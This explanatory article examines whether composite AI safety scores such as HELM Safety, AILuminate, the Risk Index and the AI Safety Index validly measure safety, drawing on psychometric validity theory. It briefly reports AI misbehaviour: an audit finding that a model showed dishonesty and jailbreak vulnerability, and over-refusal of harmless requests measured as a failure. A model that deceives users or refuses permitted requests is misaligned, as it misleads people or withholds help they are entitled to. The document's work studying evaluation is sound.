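# Validity of composite proxy metrics for AI safety evaluation

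## Which AI safety scores are composites, and what are they meant to estimate?

A composite safety score is a single number or grade that an evaluator computes from several tests of an AI system, usually by taking the mean of their results. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text and then answer questions, write code or operate other software. The tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for marking the replies. One benchmark might contain requests for help with a crime, which the model should refuse. Another might check whether the model stays truthful when a user presses it to lie. Others reuse the work of red-teamers, people who deliberately try to provoke harmful output.

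People use a composite safety score mainly to estimate something else. A company about to release a chatbot wants to know how much harm it will do once the public has it, and no test before release can observe that directly. Psychologists who score intelligence and economists who rank countries by living standards have the same problem, and their fields supply most of the vocabulary for judging such estimates.

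### The basic terms

Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a new driver is to crash in the coming year. That likelihood is the *target*, the quantity the evaluator is after. The insurer cannot observe it in advance, so it collects *proxies*, measurable stand-ins for the target: the mark in a written exam, an examiner's mark on the road, a reaction time in a simulator. If it converts all three to a scale from 0 to 100 and averages them, the result is a *composite*. For k proxies x₁ to x_k the usual formula is

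C = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_k) / k

Someone then gives the average a name, such as "safe driving". The attribute it names is the *construct*. The construct differs from the target, next year's crash rate, because it is a trait of the driver that should help explain that rate.

*Reliability* is the share of a score's variance that is not random error. If a group of drivers' test marks have a variance of 100, and repeated testing shows that 20 of that comes from luck (an easy route, a bad night's sleep), the reliability is 0.8. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of its construct. A score can be reliable without having construct validity. For example, some drivers know the examiner's route by heart, and others drive carefully beside an examiner but speed when alone. Both groups will consistently get good marks, but the marks will be misleading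 about how the first group drives on other routes and how the second drives alone.

For a chatbot, the target might be how often the deployed model gives someone dangerous help. The proxies are the share of harmful requests it refuses on a test, its score on a truthfulness test, and its record against red-teamers. Publishers call the construct "safety", "harmlessness" or "risk". In *AILUMINATE*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe the benchmark of that name from the industry consortium MLCommons. They come close to defining construct validity when they require that a benchmark "accurately measures and presents the qualities it purports to measure". Their scoring software shows why reliability is not enough. They tuned it to miss as few unsafe replies as possible, so it often flags harmless ones. A consistent error like this can leave reliability high while making every system look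 less safe than it is.

### Four published scores

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models launched HELM Safety in November 2024, and Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues describe its design in *HELM Safety*. The Center for AI Safety introduced the Risk Index in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. MLCommons publishes grades under the name AILuminate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives letter grades to companies rather than models.

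| Score | What receives it | Components | Aggregation rule | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | A model | Five benchmarks | Mean | 0 to 1, higher is safer |
| Risk Index | A model | Six tests | Mean | 0 to 100, lower is safer |
| AILuminate v1.0 | A chat system, with any filters around the model | Prompts in 12 hazard categories | Percentage of violating replies, relative to a reference system | Five grades, Poor to Excellent |
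| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | A company | 37 indicators in six domains | Mean of reviewers' grades in each domain, then mean of the domains | F (0) to A+ (4.3) |

The five parts of HELM Safety test different things. BBQ is a multiple-choice test of social bias in which the model reads a short scene and must avoid answers based on stereotypes, often by answering that it cannot know. SimpleSafetyTests contains 100 blunt requests that any model should refuse. HarmBench and Anthropic Red Team add more harmful requests and attempts at provocation. XSTest mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to "kill" a computer process, so it also penalises over-refusal (declining harmless requests). BBQ has an answer key, while the score on each of the other four is the mean of ratings from two language models acting as judges.

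Kaiyom and colleagues wanted a standard set of public results because developers were reporting narrow and idiosyncratic selections of tests. They state that HELM Safety cannot designate a model as safe, because it does not cover all risks or any one risk in much depth, and they expect even the best-scoring models to behave unsafely at times. In 2024 they also warned that high scores at the top pointed to saturation, where nearly every model passes a test. Most of the components are now marked as saturated on Stanford AIMS's data pages *HarmBench*, *XSTest*, *SimpleSafetyTests* and *Anthropic Red Team*. The *HarmBench* page draws on version 1.17.0 of the leaderboard, which includes 81 models. The leaderboard will not get harder, because volunteers have run the project since 1 June 2026 and will add no new evaluations, according to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*.

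The Center for AI Safety's index averages six tests, which measure how useful a model is to someone with dual-use virology questions, how easily attackers can subvert it when it works as an agent, how overconfident it is on difficult academic questions, how readily it lies under pressure, how much it deceives in text-based games, and how much wanton harm it does in text-based adventures. Its stated purpose is to rank frontier models on a like-for-like basis. The newsletter announcing the index listed no limitations for it and called Claude Opus 4.5, with an average of 33.6, the safest frontier model at the time. The same newsletter also reported that the developer's audit had found some vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safeguards) and a tendency to dishonesty.

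Even a simple mean requires a decision about how to treat missing results. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reprinted component scores for both indices, which it had retrieved in May. It lists Gemini 3.1 Pro with a HELM Safety average of 0.87 and a BBQ score of 0.00. The other four scores average 0.87, and including the zero would lower the mean to 0.70. Random guessing among BBQ's three options would get about a third of them right, so the zero looks more like a failed run than perfect bias, and leaving it out may well have been sensible. But the 0.87 then covers four benchmarks and is listed alongside averages over five. In the Risk Index, where lower scores are better, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 has no result for the agent test. It averages 56.3 over the other five tests, slightly better than Gemini's 57.7. It would stay ahead only if it scored below 64.5 on the missing test, as just two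 of the seven other models did.

AILuminate avoids the question of how to average different benchmarks, since every prompt gets the same verdict: the reply either violates a written standard or does not. MLCommons uses 12,000 private prompts for an official test. They cover twelve hazards, from violent crime and weapons to defamation and unqualified medical or legal advice. Ghosh and colleagues define the score S as the percentage of violating replies, and the relative ratio as

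S* = S(system) / S(reference)

The suppliers spread the prompts evenly over the hazards, so S is effectively the mean of twelve hazard-specific percentages. MLCommons takes the two best-performing models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and publicly downloadable weights, and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. A ratio to the reference of at most 0.5 earns Very Good, up to 1.5 Good, below 3 Fair, and 3 or more Poor. Only Excellent has an absolute threshold, which is at most 0.1% violating replies.

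A system's grade can therefore change even when the system has not. For example, if the reference violates the standard in 2% of replies and a chatbot does so in 0.9%, the ratio is 0.45 and the chatbot's grade is Very Good. If small open models improve until the reference rate falls to 1%, the same chatbot's ratio rises to 0.9 and its grade drops to Good. Ghosh and colleagues intend the grading to become stricter in this way, to raise expectations over time, but it means that grades from different years are not directly comparable.

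According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a good grade means that a model's risk is no higher than the reference's within the tested scope, not that the model is free of risk. The prompts are artificial and single-turn. Ghosh and colleagues add that an expert attacker would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe replies, and that the error band around one result can span several grades. MLCommons has since added French results and a draft jailbreak benchmark. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that every model tested did worse on the jailbreak prompts than under standard use, where several frontier models had rated Good or Very Good.

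The AI Safety Index is a different kind of composite because its final steps rely on human judgement. Seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies and gave letter grades by domain, though not every expert graded every domain. The Institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain. Some indicators concern model behaviour, but most concern company conduct, such as whistleblowing policies, safety frameworks, outside testing, whether the company answered the Institute's survey, and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The index's stated aim is to assess how responsibly companies develop and deploy advanced systems.

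HELM Safety is one of nine indicators for "current harms" in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. An earlier evidence sheet also included it, with November 2025 figures from version 1.16.0. Those figures suggest that one component can drive the mean, since HarmBench scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.98 while scores on all the other components were above 0.9. If a reviewer weighted the nine indicators equally, HELM Safety would make up a ninth of the domain's one-sixth share of the overall grade, or about 2%. Its actual share is unknown. A high model score also does little to raise the grade of a company that discloses little information. Alibaba Cloud received a D−, although its Qwen3.6 had the highest HELM Safety average (0.98) of the eight models with results.

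The Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and must assume official company reports are truthful. It also says that its reliance on benchmarks probably understates real harm, and it recommends treating benchmark results as a minimum estimate. The letter grades are also less precise than they look, since OpenAI's score of 2.28 appears as a C in the report's table and a C+ in its text.

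Mistral, which finished last, told Axios that the index penalises open models, which let the businesses that deploy them choose the safeguards (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). AILuminate's published grades lend this some support. Mistral Large from late 2024 earned Fair on its own and Good with a filter on its output. But anyone who can download a model can also remove its safeguards, which is why the Institute counts unprotected weights as a weakness. Changing how the score is calculated would not settle their disagreement about whether it should describe the developer's conduct or the finished product that customers use.

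### Why people want one number

Many decisions about AI systems have only two outcomes. Ghosh and colleagues say their top-level grade is for nontechnical people who have to decide whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use. To make such a decision from twelve hazard percentages, someone has to combine them, and a buyer without a published rule will do so privately, perhaps differently for each vendor. A published formula at least lets others see and dispute the trade-off. Rankings also need a single scale, and a letter grade reaches newspaper readers who wouldn't read a table of benchmark results.

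Another argument for composites is that they limit selective reporting. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and researchers were using only 12 to evaluate state-of-the-art models by March 2024. With so many available, a company can report only the few on which it does well. An outside body can prevent this by running a fixed set of tests on every model. But this benefit comes mostly from the fixed set, and would remain if the publisher listed the results side by side without averaging them.

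### From refused prompts to harm in use

Readers draw conclusions of very different strength from the same score. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.94 on the HarmBench component of HELM Safety. The most modest conclusion is that automated judges gave its replies to a few hundred harmful requests an average rating of 0.94. Accepting this requires some trust in the judges but no theory of safety.

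A slightly stronger claim is that the model would get similar results on other prompts of the same kind. The precision of that estimate depends on the number of prompts tested. If a model passes 95 of the 100 requests in SimpleSafetyTests, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100), or about 0.022, and a 95% interval extends about four percentage points either way. This calculation assumes that the 100 requests are a random sample from a larger pool, but their creators picked them by hand.

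The leaderboard's HarmBench scores are a less reliable guide to how models behave when the prompts change. Stanford AIMS notes that the leaderboard gives models the plain requests, while the original benchmark also applies 16 attack methods to them. When Kaiyom and colleagues added machine-generated jailbreak text to the requests, scores fell by 25.9% on average and the ranking of the models changed. Claude 3 Haiku scored higher than GPT-4o mini on the plain requests (0.913 to 0.849) but lower on the altered ones (0.625 to 0.765). The Future of Life Institute's evidence sheet nevertheless lists the HarmBench component under "jailbreak resistance", although it measures how models respond to plain requests.

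To call one model safer than another is to make a claim about the construct, and it needs evidence that the components reflect a common attribute or, failing that, a defence of why these parts in these proportions add up to safety. The claim that matters most to the public is stronger still: that the model is less likely to cause harm in use. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned its business readers that the company grades do not certify how safely individual models perform in production. The reason applies to model scores as well. Expected harm depends on how often each kind of situation arises, how likely the model is to fail in it, and how bad the failure is:

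expected harm = Σ (frequency × probability of failure × severity)

A benchmark estimates how often a model fails in the situations it includes, but not how often those situations arise or how much harm each failure does. Consider two imaginary chatbots. Chatbot A fails on 1% of weapons prompts and 7% of medical prompts, and Chatbot B fails on 7% and 1%. Both have a composite score of 4%, the mean of their two failure rates. Suppose that, among a million real conversations, 10 seek help with a weapon and 50,000 seek medical advice, and that the models fail at the same rates as on the test. On average, Chatbot A would then have 0.1 weapons failures and 3,500 medical failures, and Chatbot B would have 0.7 and 500. Chatbot B would do less harm unless a single weapons failure is worse than 5,000 pieces of bad medical advice.

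## Is safety one property behind the scores, or a sum of separate parts?

The imaginary Chatbots A and B had the same mean failure rate, yet one would do far more harm than the other. Perhaps each chatbot has an underlying degree of safety that the two failure rates measured badly. Or perhaps "safety" is only a name for the total of separate harms, and the mean gave those harms the wrong weights. An evaluator who holds the first view should look for better tests, while one who holds the second should debate the weights. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has a formal model for each view.

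### Reflective and formative models

In a *reflective* model, one latent variable causes all the scores. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, gives the example of how much autonomy employees feel they have. People who feel free at work tend to agree both that they do the job in their own way and that they make their own decisions, because the same feeling lies behind both answers. The equation for each score is

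xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

where η is the latent variable, λᵢ is the loading (how strongly η moves score i), and εᵢ is everything else that affects the score, including luck.

Suppose η and the scores are standardized to a variance of 1, and the εs are uncorrelated with η and with one another. The correlation between two scores is then the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 imply a correlation of 0.4. Components with positive loadings must therefore correlate positively. They are roughly interchangeable, since an evaluator who drops one still measures the same thing, but less precisely. The best weights depend on how much information each score provides about η, so choosing them is a statistical problem that can be solved with data under certain conditions.

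A *formative* model runs the other way, from the scores to the total. The usual example, which appears in *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools*, is socioeconomic status, a combination of occupation, education, residence and income. Someone who gets a pay rise gains status without gaining a degree. The equation is

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + γₖxₖ + ζ

where each γ is the contribution of one component and ζ is whatever else contributes. The components may correlate positively, negatively or not at all. Dropping one changes what the total is about. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, use the example of social interaction, measured as time spent with friends, family, coworkers and strangers. Without the coworkers, it is a different quantity.

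Bollen and Bauldry also argue that the word "formative" covers two different things. Sometimes the components really do cause a further latent variable. A stay in hospital, for instance, can make people feel less healthy, and so can other things that no survey asked about, so the equation needs its ζ. In other cases a researcher simply adds things up. Then ζ is zero, the coefficients are weights rather than causal effects, and the components need not have anything in common:

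C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

HELM Safety's formula has this form, with each of a model's five benchmark scores weighted one fifth. It is hard to see how those scores could cause a separate property inside the model.

The distinction goes back to the sociologist Hubert Blalock in the 1960s, but Bollen and Bauldry credit a 1991 article by Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox with making it widely known. Bollen and Lennox argued that the standard rules for building a test, such as choosing items that correlate with each other, do not hold without an explicit model of how the items relate to the latent variable. Choosing items that way for a formative total, which is a sum of separate parts, could mean dropping income from a measure of socioeconomic status because it correlates poorly with education.

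Whether safety is one trait or a sum of separate parts matters once a benchmark result is missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro's HELM Safety average of 0.87 leaves out BBQ, the test of social bias. If all five benchmarks reflect one trait, 0.87 still estimates the same trait as the other models' averages, with slightly more noise. If each benchmark measures a separate part of safety, 0.87 measures something different from the other averages because it excludes social bias.

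### Which model describes a safety score?

Bollen and Bauldry recommend a thought experiment with two questions. If the latent variable changed, would all the scores change with it? If one score changed, would the latent variable change?

If a developer trains a chatbot to be more reluctant to help with anything criminal, its scores on SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench and Anthropic Red Team should all rise, as they would under a reflective model. There is no obvious reason for its BBQ score to move, and its XSTest score might fall, since some of the harmless prompts in that test sound criminal. If the developer instead only adds a filter that blocks instructions for chemical weapons, a few HarmBench results improve and nothing else does. Most people would still say the system had become safer, which fits a formative total, where one part can improve without the others.

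A composite can also combine the two models. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* (Kruasom, 2026) describes structures in which each group of items reflects its own trait and the traits together form a larger construct. AILuminate plausibly fits this description. The thousand or so prompts about one hazard can serve as repeated measurements of one tendency, such as giving unqualified medical advice, while the twelve hazards add up to a total that need not reflect any single tendency. Removing a hundred random prompts from a hazard would then make its score somewhat less precise, but removing a whole hazard would change what the total measures.

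Correlations alone can't show which model is right. Edwards points out that formative components may happen to correlate just as a reflective model predicts, and that low correlations may only reflect badly designed tests. Kruasom adds that a common method or shared wording can also produce correlations. This could be happening in HELM Safety, where the same two language models judge four of the five components. Evidence that one dimension fits a set of safety scores would therefore be useful, but it would not prove that the dimension is safety. A publisher also can't justify a set of weakly correlated tests just by calling them formative after the fact.

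### The objections to formative totals

Edwards thinks formative measurement is a mistake, mainly because a total of unlike things has no clear meaning. He compares it to a survey question that asks for a single rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness to colleagues. Most survey designers would split that into three questions, and Edwards sees no reason to combine the answers afterwards. A higher total could mean improvement in all three or a large improvement in one. The component that varies most also tends to dominate the total, as HarmBench appears to do in HELM Safety.

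Edwards also objects that data on the components alone can't determine the weights in a formative model with a latent total. To estimate them, researchers have to add at least two reflective measures that the total affects, and the weights depend heavily on which measures they pick. He would rather measure each dimension separately with several reflective tests.

Bollen and Bauldry reply that if components really cause a latent variable, their effects on it should be the same whatever outcome the researcher studies, so weights that shift by more than chance show that the model is wrong. The weights in a mere composite, however, can legitimately change with the purpose. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) later answered seven common criticisms in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, which they subtitled "A Minority Report". According to *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative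 Constructs*, most authors now side with the critics.

Much of this dispute is about estimated weights. Publishers of safety composites fix their weights in advance, so they avoid the instability problem. The objection about meaning still applies, but they can easily answer much of it by printing the component scores next to the total. Justifying the fixed weights is harder, because the test results don't show what the weights should be.

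### How severity changes the ranking

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on mild cases, such as requests for an insulting joke, and on severe ones, such as requests for help making a nerve agent. The two kinds of case are equally frequent, and the evaluator considers one severe failure as bad as 100 mild ones.

| | Fails mild cases | Fails severe cases | Mean pass rate | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
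| Model A | 10% | 0.1% | 94.95% | 0.20 |
| Model B | 1% | 0.5% | 99.25% | 0.51 |

The last column is the expected harm from one mild and one severe case, where a mild failure counts as 1:

Model A: 0.10 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.20

Model B: 0.01 × 1 + 0.005 × 100 = 0.51

Model B looks much safer than Model A on the mean pass rate, but it does about two and a half times as much harm. The two models do equal harm when a severe failure counts as w = 22.5 mild ones (0.10 + 0.001w = 0.01 + 0.005w), and Model B does more harm at any higher weight.

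The correlations between scores can't determine what the weight w should be. On the same data, Model B ranks ahead of Model A with a weight of 10 (0.06 to 0.11), but behind it with a weight of 100. Factor analysis, the standard way to fit a reflective model, would weight each score by how closely it tracks the others. If severe failures were unrelated to the other kinds, this method would give them little weight, even if they could kill many people.

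Using a plain mean also implies a judgement about severity. AILuminate's overall percentage counts a defamatory reply the same as one giving instructions for a weapon, though probably nobody thinks the two are equally severe.

Severity weights magnify sampling error. With 1,000 prompts of each kind, Model A would fail about one severe prompt and Model B about five. The standard error of the difference in weighted harm would be about 0.24, so a gap of 0.31 could easily be due to chance. The gap would be two standard errors wide with about 2,500 prompts of each kind.

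Weighting real scores by how often each topic comes up can change their order in the same way. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) took the refusal rates of 20 models on AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. They multiplied each failure rate by that topic's share of queries in WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. Sexual content made up 5.93% of the queries, violence and extremism 0.79%, hate and toxicity 0.14%, and self-harm 0.05%.

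Over those four topics, Claude 3 Opus refused 85.1% of the benchmark's requests on average, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model refused 82.9%. But when failures are weighted by how often each topic comes up, Opus has about 20 per thousand queries and Llama has 14, mostly because Opus refused fewer of the sexual requests. These totals treat all failures as equally bad. Opus did better on self-harm, and it would have the better total if each self-harm failure counted more than about 160 times as much as any other failure. Yu and colleagues warn that WildChat's users are not a representative sample, and they offer the calculation as a demonstration rather than an estimate of risk.

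Severity weights have to come from people, but that does not make them arbitrary. For a trial benchmark on American teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues consulted experts and then converted the four urgency levels of a clinical scale, numbered 0 to 3, into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* uses the EQ-5D, a questionnaire on five aspects of health, as its example of a multidimensional measure. For decades, health economists have derived weights for the EQ-5D by asking members of the public questions such as how many years of life they would give up to be free of severe pain.

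### Four accounts of validity

Whether a total of this kind can be valid depends on what "valid" means, which psychologists have disagreed about for seventy years.

In their classic 1955 account of construct validity, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote that a test needs construct validation whenever people interpret it as a measure of an attribute that has no operational definition (quoted in *The Benchmark Trap*, 2026). Anxiety, for example, can't be measured directly, so a researcher starts with a theory that links it to other things and checks whether the scores behave as the theory predicts. A theory of AI safety might predict that scores rise after safety training, fall when someone strips out the safeguards, and are lower for models that cause more incidents. Each prediction that comes true supports both the test and the theory, but when one fails, it can be hard to tell whether the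 test or the theory is wrong.

Samuel Messick held that researchers validate the inferences they draw from a test score, not the test itself. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) adopts this principle in applying his theory to software that grades machine-written text. A HELM Safety score, for example, may be good evidence that a model refuses blunt requests for help with crimes but poor evidence that it is fit for release, so it makes no sense to ask whether the benchmark itself is valid. Messick also counted the social consequences of using a test as part of its validity, which many of his colleagues thought went too far.

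Michael Kane turned this principle into a procedure. The evaluator writes out every step from the score to the decision and looks for the weakest one. One such argument goes from Claude Opus 4.7's score of 0.94 on HarmBench to a claim about harm in use. A decision to release the model would add another step, that the remaining risk is low enough. The argument can be sound without referring to a trait called safety, unless one of its steps relies on that trait.

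Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected most of this in 2004. They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Shoe size predicts reading ability quite well among primary-school children, because both increase with age. But it doesn't measure reading ability, since differences in reading ability don't cause differences in shoe size. Correlations and useful predictions may therefore help to show that a test is valid, but they don't make it valid. Stenner, Burdick and Stone, in *Formative and Reflective Models*, take up Borsboom's question of what causes the variation an instrument detects, and complain that researchers often leave it out. For a safety benchmark, the cause might be the model's dispositions, but it might also be the leniency of the judge.

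The accounts differ most on whether a formative total can be valid. If validity requires the attribute to cause the scores, a formative composite cannot be a valid measure of safety, because a total does not cause its own parts. Kane's approach does not rule such a composite out. The disagreement is partly about what "measure" means. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) places measurement on a spectrum from representational, where numbers express how objects relate to one another, to pragmatic, where people construct a number to serve a purpose. A consumer price index is a pragmatic measure. Economists don't treat inflation as a hidden cause of the prices of bread and rent, but they can still identify when an index includes the wrong goods or gives them the wrong weights.

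A formative safety score should be treated the same way. Borsboom's test is right for each component meant to measure a disposition, such as a model's readiness to help with crimes. The total should be judged by whether it includes the right harms, whether its weights are defensible, and whether it supports the decision someone wants to base on it.

### Bringing these ideas to AI

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought much of this vocabulary to machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They asked researchers to separate the construct they care about from how they operationalise it, and to gather evidence that the two match. In tools that predict reoffending, for example, the construct is whether someone will commit another crime, but the data are usually arrest records, which also depend on where the police patrol. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) summarises Jacobs and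 Wallach as showing that fairness metrics routinely measure something other than their stated target.

In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) set out four levels that an evaluator should keep apart. For a safety test, the background concept is everything people might mean by "safety". The systematised concept is one explicit definition, such as "the system rarely gives usable help with a listed set of crimes". The instrument consists of the prompts, the judge and the formula, and the measurements are the scores they produce.

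Wallach and colleagues observe that AI researchers tend to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) traces the four levels to the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, and describes validity problems as slippage between levels. For example, if the definition mentions usable help but the judge marks down any reply that discusses a crime, the slippage is between the definition and the instrument. Nobody can tell whether the judge is wrong without a definition to check it against.

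In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues start instead with the claim someone wants to make and ask what kinds of validity evidence it needs. A high score on a set of mathematics problems may show that a model can solve problems of that type, but concluding that the model can reason in general takes more evidence. This is close to Kane's approach. It also suits the way people use AI benchmarks, since the person who relies on a score often didn't design the test.

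The Center for AI Safety promotes its Risk Index as a like-for-like comparison because every model takes the same tests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that applying the same procedure to every system is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. For example, if the goal is to compare how models behave worldwide, a test that gives every model the same English prompts could still overrate a model whose safety training was only in English.

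### How often do benchmark authors say what they measure?

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined all kinds of language model benchmarks, not only safety tests. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then selected and coded the final 445.

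Of the papers, 78.2% define the phenomenon they set out to measure. But the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of all the papers have a widely agreed definition. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example of a contested concept and say alignment benchmarks often have this problem. Those benchmarks made up only 8.1% of the set, so the overall percentages mainly describe tests of ability.

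In 61.2% of the papers in the same review, the phenomenon being measured is a composite of several abilities, and in 36.5% it is a single whole. Bean and colleagues advise authors to measure each part of a composite separately, though they accept that combining measures can help when no single one is adequate.

Of the papers, 53.4% offer some evidence of construct validity. This standard was easy to meet, since authors only had to suggest that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. These figures are approximate, since agreement averaged 0.524 when reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

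Yu and colleagues looked at safety benchmarks, which they defined broadly enough to include tests of bias, privacy and robustness. They searched preprints and machine-learning, language-processing and fairness conferences, and checked by hand that each paper introduced a benchmark. They stopped finding new practices after about 160 papers, but continued to 210 to make sure. This is a reasonable way to find out which practices exist, but not to estimate exactly how common each one is, and Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative.

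The study of 210 benchmarks does not count how many define safety. The nearest figure is that 79 (38%) tie their definitions or proxies to an established framework, regulation or social standard. That is a stricter requirement than having a definition, so the figure does not contradict the 78.2% in the review by Bean and colleagues. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks specify which risks they leave out.

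The results for severity are worse. A pass or fail rate is the main or only measure in 166 benchmarks (79%). Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those justify the levels by citing earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. The other 22 rely on the authors' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. Yu and colleagues found no severity levels in AILuminate or in three of the five parts of HELM Safety (BBQ, XSTest and HarmBench). Weighting either score by severity would first require grading the prompts.

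## When do several correlated proxies identify the target?

By Borsboom's standard, a refusal test measures a model's readiness to help with crimes only if differences in that readiness cause the differences in scores. Nobody can observe the readiness directly, so evaluators often point out that models that do well on one set of harmful requests tend to do well on others. Since 1904, statisticians have studied what such agreement between tests can establish. They call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data and the stated assumptions would leave only one possible value for it. Three proxies can be enough to identify how strongly each depends on a common cause, but they don't show whether that cause is the target.

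### From three correlations to three loadings

In the standardized reflective model with independent errors, the correlation between two scores is the product of their loadings. Three proxies therefore give three equations:

r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂

r₁₃ = λ₁λ₃

r₂₃ = λ₂λ₃

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third removes λ₂ and λ₃:

λ₁² = r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃

Suppose three refusal tests have correlations of r₁₂ = 0.72, r₁₃ = 0.63 and r₂₃ = 0.56. Then λ₁² is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the first loading is 0.9. The second is 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8 and the third is 0.63 / 0.9 = 0.7. The latent variable accounts for 81% of the variance in the first test, 64% in the second and 49% in the third. Two tests would not be enough to determine the loadings, because any pair of loadings with a product of 0.72, such as 0.9 and 0.8 or 1 and 0.72, would give the same correlation.

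The result depends heavily on the tests' errors being independent. Suppose the same automated judge marks the first two tests, and its leniency towards some models raises their correlation from 0.72 to 0.80. The formula now gives loadings of 0.95, 0.84 and 0.66, so the two tests that share a judge look better than they are and the third looks worse. The three correlations would not reveal the mistake, because three equations in three unknowns usually have a solution. Occasionally the solution is impossible. Correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 would require λ₁² = 1.28, though no loading can exceed 1. *Algebraic tests of general Gaussian latent tree models* (2018) treats such inequalities as implications of a one-factor model.

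Dividing by a correlation is also unreliable when a test barely separates the models. Stewart and Botter (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, started with the four HELM Safety datasets that might measure refusal of dangerous prompts and found three saturated. The little variation left in a saturated test is mostly noise, and so are its correlations with other tests, so a ratio of such correlations can take almost any value.

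Even perfect data would not determine the sign, scale or name of η. Reversing the signs of η and all three loadings gives the same correlations, so η could represent either safety or dangerousness until someone checks what the tests reward. Its variance is set to 1 by convention. A model one unit above average is better on η, but that unit does not convert into incidents per million conversations.

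A factor shared by several correlated proxies may not be the target it is named after. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports a single dominant factor in how models respond to MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, and concludes that "safety is unidimensional". The paper also cites research on models' internals suggesting that one internal direction controls refusal. Together, these findings are reasonable evidence for a general tendency to refuse. But few people would call that tendency safety, because a model that refused every request, harmful or not, would score highest on this factor.

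### What a fourth proxy can test

A fourth proxy adds three correlations but only one loading, which leaves something over for checking the model. If one latent variable lies behind all four scores and the errors are independent, then

r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃

because each product equals λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄. These equalities are the *tetrad constraints*. If the fourth test has a loading of 0.6, it correlates with the others at 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42, and all three products are 0.3024. Now let the third and fourth tests share a judge whose habits raise their correlation from 0.42 to 0.60. The product r₁₂r₃₄ rises to 0.432 and the other two stay where they were, so the one-factor model fails.

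The idea comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who found that school marks in Classics, French, English and mathematics were strongly correlated and argued that a single general intelligence explained the correlations (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable*).

With real scores the products will never be exactly equal, so the evaluator has to judge whether they differ by more than chance would explain. The sample size for this test is the number of models, not the number of prompts. Even with the 81 models on the HELM Safety leaderboard, an observed correlation of 0.64 would have a 95% interval from about 0.49 to 0.75, and the interval should be wider because many of those models are closely related. A test this imprecise will often fail to reject a one-factor model that is wrong.

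Some wrong models pass however large the sample. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012) points out that all three products are also equal when one latent variable causes three of the scores and a different one causes the fourth. Suppose the fourth test measures honesty with a loading of 0.8, and honesty correlates at 0.75 with the tendency to refuse. Its correlations with the three refusal tests are then exactly what they would be if it measured refusal with a loading of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. With two tests of refusal and two of honesty, only one of the three equalities has to hold, so the mistake can be detected. *Measuring Latent Causal Structure* (2010) notes that when two different groups of four scores each pass, the two groups may have different latent variables behind them.

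Curved relationships can lead a tetrad test to reject a correct one-factor explanation or accept a false one. The tetrad constraints assume linear relationships, but benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so they tend to flatten out among the best models. Ying and colleagues show that if two of the four scores also depend on the square of the latent variable, the constraints fail even though a single latent variable explains all the correlations. They also construct a case in which one score directly influences another, by an amount that depends on the latent variable, and the constraints hold exactly although the one-factor explanation is false.

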